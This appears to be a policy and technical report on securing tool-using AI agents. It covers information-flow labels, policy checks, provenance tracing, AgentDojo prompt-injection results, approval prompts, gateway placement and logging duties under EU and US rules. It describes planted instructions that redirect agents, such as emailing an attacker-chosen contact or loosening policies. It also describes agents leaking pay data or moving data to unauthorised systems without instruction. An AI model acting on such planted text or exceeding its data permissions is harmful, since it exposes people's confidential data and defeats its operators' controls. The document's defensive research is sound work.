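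2. The model asks a second model, which has no tools, to write a summary from the sales and customer data.
3. The software stores the summary in another variable. Its label lists the 300 people who may read both sources.
4. The model calls the chat tool with that variable as the message. All 250 members of the channel are among the 300, so the post goes ahead.

If the model includes the pay table in step 2, the summary's label shrinks to Ortiz alone, and the software blocks the post. Fetching the pay table no longer blocks unrelated messages, because the table never entered the first model's context.

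In some tasks, the first model needs information about the hidden data to choose the next step. FIDES lets it query the second model and restrict the form of the answer, such as to yes or no. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so a company may decide to let it through. The company should also count the queries, since 18 yes-or-no answers can identify one salary among 180,000 possible values.

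The guarantee also covers only data that passes directly into a call. If the agent messages a colleague only when that colleague's pay is above a threshold, the message reveals something about the pay table without containing any data from it. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would rule out nearly every visible action after the agent reads anything confidential.

In *Agent-Sentry*, Sequeira and Iqbal (2026) leave the data in the model's context and try to trace each argument back to its source. The model must report each value's source and whether it copied, derived or invented the value. Software then checks some of those reports by searching the source for the value. In one set of test tasks, the user sometimes wants to email a contact called Lily White, and at other times a planted instruction tells the agent to email her. A list of approved recipients can't distinguish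 these cases, but a trace can show whether her address came from the user's request or from text that a stranger could have written.

Tracing works best on values that an agent copies exactly, such as addresses and account numbers. It works less well on the sales assistant's message, where the pay data might appear as an average that is not in the table. Sequeira and Iqbal also acknowledge that an attacker may have misled the model that reports the sources.

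### How the systems perform in tests

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a collection of simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks in which some of the emails, files and web pages contain planted instructions. Researchers measure how often the agent carries out those instructions and how often it still completes the user's task.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to run the agent and write the policies. Attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without Progent and 1.0% with it, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. In these tests the software automatically approved every expansion of the policy, to imitate a careless user. When the initial policy stayed fixed for the whole task, attacks succeeded in 2.5% of cases, so most of the protection came from a policy written before the agent had read anything an attacker could influence.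 On another benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its policies, and that hostile text in a tool's result could lead the system to loosen those policies. The solver addresses the second objection if somebody reviews the expansions it flags, but the first remains. Progent also can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions a task needs, such as a false message to an approved recipient.

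FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when Costa and colleagues enforced suitable policies, largely because it is designed to block any consequential call that untrusted text could have influenced. The number of tasks the agent could still complete is more informative. With OpenAI's o1 model and the same policies, FIDES completed 16% more tasks than an agent that used labels without hiding any data.

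Sequeira and Iqbal compared their system with Progent and CaMeL. CaMeL derives a plan from the user's request before the agent reads any outside data, then holds the agent to that plan. They used runs from AgentDojo and from AgentDyn, whose tasks are more open-ended.

| System | Harmless runs allowed | Attacks blocked | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry, hand-written detectors, tested on new runs | 87.1% | 93.2% | 5.46 |
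| Agent-Sentry, hand-written detectors, tested on the runs used to set it up | 95.1% | 94.3% | 5.46 |
| Agent-Sentry, trained classifier, tested on new runs | 69.1% | 91.2% | 4.30 |
| Progent, one fixed policy per agent | 93.7% | 88.4% | 4.26 |
| CaMeL | 31.0% | 99.3% | 26.60 |

Sequeira and Iqbal report the second row's figures in their abstract. They argue this is fair because whoever writes policies for Progent and CaMeL can also see what the tasks involve. The first row is still the better guide to how Agent-Sentry would handle unfamiliar tasks. The comparison also puts Progent at a disadvantage because it used one policy per agent, leaving out the task-specific policies that are Progent's main idea. The CaMeL figures come from a competitor's test.

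Small differences in the table mean little. The averages give equal weight to seven kinds of agent, and the shopping agent had only 11 harmless runs, so a different result in one of those runs would move the average by 1.3 points. Agent-Sentry leads Progent by only 1.4 points in the second row. The large differences are more believable. CaMeL stops nearly everything harmful, but it is slow, and it blocks most legitimate work because many tasks can't be planned before the agent has read something.

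On a larger set of tasks that Sequeira and Iqbal generated themselves, the trained classifier did much better, allowing 96.4% of harmless runs and blocking 96.8% of attacks. It referred only 3.1% of decisions to a language model judge, which takes about 1.2 seconds per decision, while the other checks together take under ten milliseconds per run. The judge alone did nearly as well, allowing 98.0% of harmless runs and blocking 95.4% of attacks, but with a less carefully written prompt those figures fell to 82.0% and 75.5%. A company that relies on a language model to approve calls should expect its results to depend heavily on the prompt's wording.

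Checks can also help an agent finish its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes small programs that examine a call's arguments and the current state of a database before a change goes through. On the paper's benchmark, the programs raised the task completion rate by preventing silent errors that the agent couldn't have recovered from.

These tests have two limits that matter for the sales case. Many used models at least a year old, and newer models may follow planted instructions less often. More importantly, the attack figures measure protection against outsiders. They don't show how often a check would catch an agent that reads the pay table and posts too much when no attacker is involved.

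### Asking a person

When the rules can't settle a case, the gateway can hold the call and ask Ortiz. This works well if it happens rarely and Ortiz reads the question. Kolluri and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, where people who see frequent prompts start approving them without looking. The evidence they cite dates from 2011 and 2016, before today's agents. Invariant Labs and NIST have both described users of agents getting into the habit of approving everything, but there seems to be no published measurement of how quickly people's attention declines.

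Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 runs, 100 of which contain an attack. With its best error rates, Agent-Sentry would stop about 97 of the attacks and about 3,600 harmless runs. If a person had to review each stopped run, fewer than 3% of the prompts would involve a real attack. A reviewer who always clicked "allow" would be right about 97% of the time but would let through every attack the software had caught.

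The most direct remedy is to ask for approval less often. Kolluri and colleagues counted how many approvals different designs would need on AgentDojo, using OpenAI's o3-mini model. Their system, Prudentia, builds on FIDES but also tells the model which rules apply, so it can plan around them.

| Design | Approvals needed in total | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
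| A person approves only calls that break a label rule | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES, which also hides data in variables | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

No people took part. The researchers counted the calls that would have needed approval and assumed that a person would have approved them. They counted only completed tasks, so approvals in failed tasks don't appear. Even so, the fall from 48 to 17 is large, and the share of tasks completed did not drop.

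Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a piece of data instead of each call that follows from it. If an email contains ten things to do, the user can approve the email once and the agent can then carry out all ten. That saves nine prompts, but if an attacker has slipped an eleventh item into the email, the user approves that too. This makes sense for a short email that Ortiz will read to the end, but much less for a 40-page document.

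Progent sends a reviewer only the updates that would expand the policy, which were 6% of those proposed on AgentDojo. No attacks succeeded when the reviewer knew what to look for, and 1.0% succeeded when the software approved every update. The small gap is encouraging because it means the protection doesn't depend much on the reviewer staying alert.

The prompt's content probably matters as much as how often it appears. Ortiz has nothing to judge if she sees only "Allow post_message?", but she has a reason to stop if she sees "This message may contain data from the pay table, which 249 of the channel's 250 members may not see". The gateway can build that sentence from its labels. It should not use the agent's own explanation, since a planted instruction could have shaped it. Kolluri and colleagues likewise recommend showing the labels and the origin of the data, but leave the design of such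 prompts to future work.

A tool can also request confirmation through MCP while it is handling a call. In the July announcement, the database company Supabase gave the example of a query that would delete data. The answer comes back through the agent's software, so for important decisions the company's authorisation server should collect the approval instead. If an agent runs at night, nobody is available to confirm its calls, so those that need confirmation must wait until morning or fail.

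### Where to put the check

A company can put its checks in a central gateway, inside each agent's software, or at each tool.

| | Central gateway | Inside the agent's software | At the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All calls that pass through it, from any agent | One agent's calls, including those to its built-in tools | All calls to one tool, whatever route they take |
| Facts available | Calls and results across many tools | Those of this agent, plus everything in the model's context | The tool's current data and permissions |
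| Added delay | The check and usually a trip across the network | The check | The check |
| If it fails | Every agent behind it stops or runs unchecked | One agent is affected | One tool is affected |
| Who controls it | The company's platform or security team | The agent's developer | The tool's operator |

Where a check can run depends partly on the rule it enforces. A rule about a single call can be enforced anywhere. A rule that depends on earlier calls requires information from across tools, which a single tool doesn't have. Hiding data in variables changes what the model receives, so the agent's software has to do it.

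Shi and colleagues built Progent in two versions that show the trade-off between leaving the agent unchanged and covering more of its tools. One is a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its MCP servers, much as a gateway does. A user can install it without changing the agent, so it suits products whose code the user can't see, but it doesn't cover built-in tools that never use MCP. The other is a library that the agent's developer adds with a few lines of code, and it covers the built-in tools as well.

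*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) also puts the check inside the agent's software. The model can only propose an action, and separate code decides whether to carry it out, ask for confirmation or refuse. The same code handles local tools, MCP servers, plug-ins and sub-agents, so a new plug-in is subject to the same rules. Jin and colleagues claim no formal guarantee of safety. An intruder who controls the agent's program could also switch off a check inside it, which is the main argument for a second check outside the program.

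If each developer in an organisation with many agents maintains a separate copy of the rules, the organisation may have 50 slightly different versions of its policy on pay data. A gateway lets one team change the policy for every agent at once. Körbächer (2026), in *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28*, observes that MCP's July revision shifts work from the teams that build applications to the teams that run shared infrastructure. However, the infrastructure teams may know little about a particular task, and they will receive the complaints when a rule blocks it.

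A central gateway is also a single point of failure. If it works 99.9% of the time, it is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and during those minutes agents either can't use their tools or can use them unchecked. The company has to decide in advance which calls to allow during an outage. It could let agents keep reading public data but block any call that touches restricted data or sends messages. That rule has to be in the agents' software or the tools, because the gateway can't apply it while it is down.

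Checks at the tool are the best protection against out-of-date facts. The gateway may have looked up the channel's members an hour ago, and an administrator may have added 30 people since. The chat system has the current list when it posts the message. It has no record that the agent has read the pay table, but the gateway can send L with the call so the chat system can compare L with the current members. Both systems would need a shared format for such labels, and MCP doesn't yet define one.

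## Laws, standards and the division of responsibility

A company can set up its own gateway as it likes, but only a law or a contract can make another company that runs the chat system check a label, keep a log or hand the log over. The European Union's AI Act directly requires logging, but only for certain uses of AI and from December 2027 at the earliest. The United States and Singapore rely mostly on voluntary guidance.

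### Logging under the EU AI Act

The Act divides most of its duties between providers, which develop an AI system and supply it under their own name, and deployers, which use one in their work. In the sales case, the company that built the agent is the provider and Ortiz's employer is the deployer. If the Act classes the system as high-risk, three articles set out what each must do about logs.

| Article | Who must act | What it requires |
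|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and report serious incidents |

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act calls for traceability that suits the system's intended purpose. The system's logs must help identify when it may present a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor it after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in operation. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces these three requirements from the Act.

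Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. For other systems, it doesn't mention an identifier for the delegation, a format shared with other tools, or protection against tampering. A log might therefore comply without showing an investigator which task opened the pay table.

Who must keep a log depends on who has it "under its control". The builder controls the agent's log if it runs the agent online, but the employer controls the log if it runs the software on its own machines. Articles 19 and 26 cover only logs that the AI system itself generates, so they don't require the operator of a separate chat system to keep anything.

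Logs must be kept for at least six months, and for long enough to suit the system's purpose. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change this period, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Suppose a high-risk agent discloses somebody's pay on 4 January 2028. If six months is long enough for that kind of system, the log can lawfully be deleted in early July, before an employee who learns of the disclosure in August could ask for it.

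Article 26 also sets an order for reporting serious incidents. According to the appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*, the deployer tells the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. If the deployer can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duties. An employer may therefore need its own evidence to explain a fault in software it didn't write.

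### What the July 2026 amendment changed

The AI Act's logging duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act with a regulation that took effect on 27 July. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that lawmakers separated the AI changes from a larger package so that the new dates would apply in time.

The National Law Review reports that stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment, education and credit assessment, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, a delay of 16 months. AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, has until 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months. The wording of the basic logging duty in Article 12 has not changed, so builders can start designing their logs now.

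The Act also generally exempts high-risk systems on the market before the relevant date, until their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether a new model or an added tool would count.

The amendment also changes incident reporting for providers under the exclusive supervision of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, these providers must report serious incidents with high-risk systems directly to that office.

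### When an agent with general tools counts as high-risk

Almost any agent is an AI system under the Act, since the definition is broad, as Latham & Watkins' *Deciphering the EU AI Act* points out. Whether a stand-alone agent is high-risk depends mostly on its intended purpose, which is the use its provider describes in instructions, advertising and technical documents. Neither the number of tools nor the sensitivity of the data settles it. The same agent could fall on either side of the line:

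| Task | Likely classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise fourth-quarter sales | Not high-risk | The Act doesn't list this use |
| Report total staff costs by department | Probably not high-risk | The task uses pay data but doesn't evaluate individuals |
| Rank staff for promotion | High-risk | The Act lists decisions about promotion |
| Screen job applicants | High-risk | The Act lists recruitment |

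A system with a listed use can fall outside the category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task. This exception doesn't apply if the system profiles people, such as by ranking staff.

The sales summary therefore falls outside the logging duties even though it exposed pay data. Those duties depend on what the system is for, but the leak came from a combination of tools that had little to do with its purpose. This is a serious gap if the aim is to record everything agents do, though the EU wrote the category to protect people from harmful decisions about them.

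General-purpose agents also raise the question of who counts as the provider. Suppose the builder sells the sales assistant only for sales work, and Ortiz's employer starts using it to rank staff for promotion. By changing the intended purpose, the employer can become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 and must then ensure that the system logs events properly. The employer may be unable to do this because it can't change how the purchased software works. An employer should settle this before it allows the new use.

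The Commission is still working out how to apply the categories. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems. A provider that decides its system has a listed use but isn't high-risk must still register it in an EU database, so the authorities will at least be able to see which providers have judged themselves exempt. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration requirement, but lawmakers kept it in a lighter form, according to the law firm Freshfields.

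### The United States

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative supports standards that industry develops, encourages open protocols for agents, and researches agents' security and identity. The identity project and NIST's October design tenets fit within that research. None of this requires a company to keep a log, but a company can't easily demand compatible logs from its suppliers until a standard exists.

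In May, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced joint guidance for companies that adopt agents, together with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026). According to Covington's *CISA Releases Guidance on the Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), the guidance sets out five categories of security risk and gives practical advice on design and management.

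NIST, NSA and CISA next addressed incident response in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026). The document calls advanced AI "super intelligence (SI)", the term that a September 2026 presidential order directs federal agencies to use. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

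The fifth practice is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. The last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Organisations should also set up a channel through which outsiders can report incidents to them. Such a channel can matter a great deal. For example, Salesforce and Salesloft, rather than Cloudflare's own monitoring, alerted the company to the theft of its data.

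The practices apply to "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies or controls. If the sales assistant broke an unwritten rule about pay data, that could qualify. The GitHub attack would not, because the agencies count a planted instruction as an instruction. An organisation may therefore need to know what an agent read before it can tell whether an incident was a control incident.

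In its announcement, the NSA (2026) strongly encourages all organisations that use SI to adopt the practices, which is a wider reach than the document itself gives them. Its examples include agents moving sensitive data to unauthorised internal systems, which is close to what happened in the sales case.

A White House budget office memorandum sets binding logging requirements for US federal civilian agencies. In August 2026, CISA released a design to help agencies meet them, and Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* reports that other organisations can also use its assessment tools. Agencies using the design assess whether they could use their logs to detect an attack and reconstruct it afterwards, which is a better test than how much data they store.

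For private companies, the most direct pressure may come from prosecutors. On 3 December 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on judging compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use SI. Prosecutors will ask whether a company's records reliably show what people instructed and what the system did. Robinson (2026) reports that the suggested questions include whether independent staff can reconstruct an agent's actions across systems and outside companies. To do this for the sales summary, the employer would need the tool operator's records as well as its own.

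The memo creates no new legal duties and requires no particular method of record-keeping. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) adds that the Department of Justice doesn't intend to be a "general regulator" of AI. But prosecutors consider compliance programmes when they decide how to treat a company, so a company has good reason to prepare if it expects scrutiny, and much less reason if it thinks a federal investigation is unlikely.

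One of the memo's examples is zero data retention, where a model provider doesn't store prompts or outputs. Prosecutors should ask whether that choice was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence. Zero data retention protects privacy, but it also means the provider no longer holds a copy of the model's inputs outside the control of the agent's builder. An employer could still use zero data retention and keep its own encrypted copies for a limited time.

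### Singapore's framework and the OWASP list

Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The voluntary framework is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. It recommends that these organisations assess and limit the risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and help users take responsibility for how they use agents.

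The framework limits risk partly by restricting which tools and data an agent can reach, so it covers the sales assistant whether or not sales is a high-risk field. Under the framework, organisations should divide responsibilities both internally and with outside parties such as model developers and tool providers. The companies set the terms themselves, so the framework is useful for planning a contract negotiation but doesn't help a customer whose supplier won't negotiate.

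OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from December 2025, lists risks from the attacker's perspective. The table pairs each risk with a record that would help an investigator recognise it, but the pairing is not part of OWASP's list.

| OWASP risk | Helpful record |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | What the agent read before it acted |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The arguments of each call and the scope of the delegation |
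| Identity and privilege abuse | The user, agent and credential behind each call |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Versions and fingerprints of models and tools |
| Unexpected code execution | Processes started and files changed |
| Memory and context poisoning | The origin of each stored note |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Authenticated messages between agents |
| Cascading failures | Traces linked across all the agents |
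| Human-agent trust exploitation | What an approval prompt showed the person |
| Rogue agents | An inventory, and a log that the agent can't alter |

OWASP's newer list of ten risks has no separate entry for poor logging. Its better-known list for web applications does, and its earlier catalogue of threats to agents included "repudiation and untraceability". A company that uses only the newer list as its checklist could therefore address all ten risks and still be unable to reconstruct an incident.

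### Research proposals that came first

Researchers proposed many of these measures before companies had connected agents to dozens of tools. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan and colleagues assessed three ways to learn where, why and by whom agents are used. Agent identifiers would show which agent is involved in an interaction. Real-time monitoring would flag problems as they happen, and activity logs would let people examine them later. The researchers also considered how visibility can reduce users' privacy and concentrate power in the companies that collect the records, drawbacks that vendors rarely stress.

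Chan and colleagues also considered agents that people run for themselves, which no central company can monitor. They suggested that suppliers of computing power and software services might be able to oversee these agents. For example, a tool operator can refuse an agent that doesn't identify itself. This is still one of the few ways to deal with an employee's personal agent, provided the agent doesn't use the employee's login.

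The 2025 paper *Infrastructure for AI Agents* shifted the focus from monitoring agents to building shared systems around them. These systems would attribute actions to particular agents and people, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm. The paper's proposals included tying an agent's identity to a person or company, certifying its properties, reporting incidents and reversing the agent's actions.

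Progress since then has been uneven. Token exchange can identify both a user and an agent in one credential, gateways can monitor calls as they happen, and OpenTelemetry has fields for an agent's identity. Few of these measures are compulsory. Methods for reversing an agent's actions seem to have advanced least, perhaps because reversal is often impossible. For example, 249 people would still know the pay figures even if the chat system deleted the message.

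### One leak, four companies

Suppose one company provides the sales assistant's model, a second built the agent and runs it online, a third runs the pay and chat systems, and the fourth is Ortiz's employer, in the EU. After the pay figures appear in the channel, each supplier can say that its part worked. The model produced a call from the text it received, the agent's software sent the call, and the chat system accepted a valid token. The evidence is spread between them:

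| Company | Records it holds | What may oblige it to share them |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's inputs and outputs, unless the contract rules out storage | Its contract with the builder, including data protection terms |
| Agent builder | Ortiz's request, the calls and results, and software versions | Its contract with the employer, including data protection terms |
| Tool operator | The reading of the pay table, the message, and the channel's members | Its contract with the employer, including data protection terms |
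| Employer | Sign-on and gateway logs, the inventory, and any approvals | Regulators, courts, and employees' right to see data about themselves |

The AI Act adds little here because the sales summary isn't high-risk. Providers of general-purpose models must give builders documentation about a model's capabilities and limits, but this documentation doesn't show what happened in a particular run.

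The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does more, because pay figures are personal data. The employer is the "controller" because it decides why and how to use the data. The suppliers will usually be "processors", which handle the data on the employer's behalf. Their contracts must require them to help the employer meet its duties and to supply the information needed to show compliance. If the builder passes personal data to the model provider, it must place the same obligations on that provider.

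A processor that learns of a breach must tell the controller without undue delay. The controller must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The Commission has proposed amending the GDPR, but White & Case says the changes are still being negotiated, and Freshfields expects agreement in the first half of 2027.

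The notification duty may not help much in the sales case, because the chat system's operator received an ordinary message from an authorised account and has no reason to suspect a breach. The employer is the company most likely to realise that 249 people shouldn't have seen the message. If the agent had leaked a confidential sales forecast that contained no personal data, the GDPR wouldn't apply, and the employer would depend on whatever its contracts provide.

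The AI Act partly addresses the problem for high-risk systems. It requires the provider to have a written agreement with suppliers of the system's tools and components, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. This works less well with MCP, because an employer can connect a tool that the agent's builder has never heard of. The builder and the tool operator then have no contract with each other. The requirement also exempts suppliers of most free, open-source tools, which include many MCP servers.

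Even willing companies can't share records they have deleted, so the shortest retention period limits how long a complete investigation is possible. Suppose the builder keeps logs for 180 days, the tool operator for 90, and the employer's sign-on system for 30. The employer can collect all three only during the first 30 days. It needs to save its own sign-on logs at once, but it can wait ten days for the tool operator to answer a request, as long as the request arrives within the operator's 90 days.

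The 30-day figure is realistic. Robinson (2026), in *Microsoft spotlights agent identity preview in a week of government scrutiny*, reports that Microsoft's sign-in and audit logs for agents expire after seven to 30 days unless the customer sends them elsewhere. Six months is six to 26 times as long.

Records also affect how the companies should divide the blame. The employer chose the connections and the channel, so it would bear much of the responsibility if the agent had always behaved this way. But suppose the agent first opened the pay table on 4 January, the day after the builder switched to a new model. That would shift responsibility towards the builder, especially if it gave no warning of the change. The employer could make this argument only if the log includes the model's version. Amazon Web Services' *Incident Response Preparation AI Systems* (2026) lists version history among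 the evidence that customers lack, along with prompts, outputs and records of agents' decisions.

A contract can close most of these gaps. It should specify which identifiers each supplier logs, how long it keeps them, and how quickly it answers a request. It should also require suppliers to stop deleting relevant records when the employer reports an incident, and to give notice before a model or tool changes. Before signing, the employer can ask every supplier for its records of one test run and check that they can be matched, since records that can't be matched in a test are unlikely to be usable together in a dispute.

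### Binding rules, voluntary standards or the market

One argument for binding rules is that the people harmed by missing records can't make companies keep them. Employees whose salary details leaked, for example, have no say in how long the chat system keeps its logs, and the company that would pay to store them may prefer that nobody finds the cause. Missing records also usually can't be recovered. Amazon Web Services warns that evidence nobody collected before an incident doesn't exist, so a court order issued afterwards can't replace a duty to log.

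A law that prescribes exact log fields may soon be out of date, since MCP began retiring its logging feature less than two years after its release and OpenTelemetry's names for agents can still change. But under a general duty like Article 12, a company can comply with a log that nobody can link to any other. Lawmakers could avoid much of both problems by requiring a result, such as the ability to reconstruct any chosen run within ten days, and leaving the format to standards bodies. Inspectors could test compliance by choosing runs at random. The law would still have to limit what companies store, or they could use it to justify recording everything employees ask their agents.

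Voluntary standards can change as quickly as the technology, and engineers who run the systems can help write them. They are also necessary whatever the law requires, because companies can't combine their logs unless they agree on identifiers. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, already recommends keeping records of at least the prompts, outputs, tool calls and queries to any system that retrieves information for the model.

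A company with something to hide can ignore a voluntary standard. Incident reporting is the hardest part to keep voluntary, because a company that discloses its incidents can look less safe than a competitor that stays silent. Customers and prosecutors can put some pressure on companies to comply. In its memo, the Justice Department calls the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence informative for judging compliance, so a company that departs from common practice may eventually have to explain why.

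Vendors and buyers can act fastest. MoonPay bought a gateway because it wanted to know what its own assistants were doing, and it didn't need a law on agents' logs to prompt it. Microsoft is previewing separate identities for agents that run on employees' computers, including other companies' products such as Claude Code. It is also previewing a firewall that inspects traffic to remote MCP servers. Vendors compete to improve such products, and buyers can test them on their own work.

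Buyers, though, mostly want to protect themselves. They have less reason to pay for records that would help an outsider bring a claim against them, or to keep those records after they no longer need them. A large bank may be able to make its suppliers log a delegation identifier and keep it for two years, but a firm with 20 employees will probably have to accept the standard contract and its retention period.
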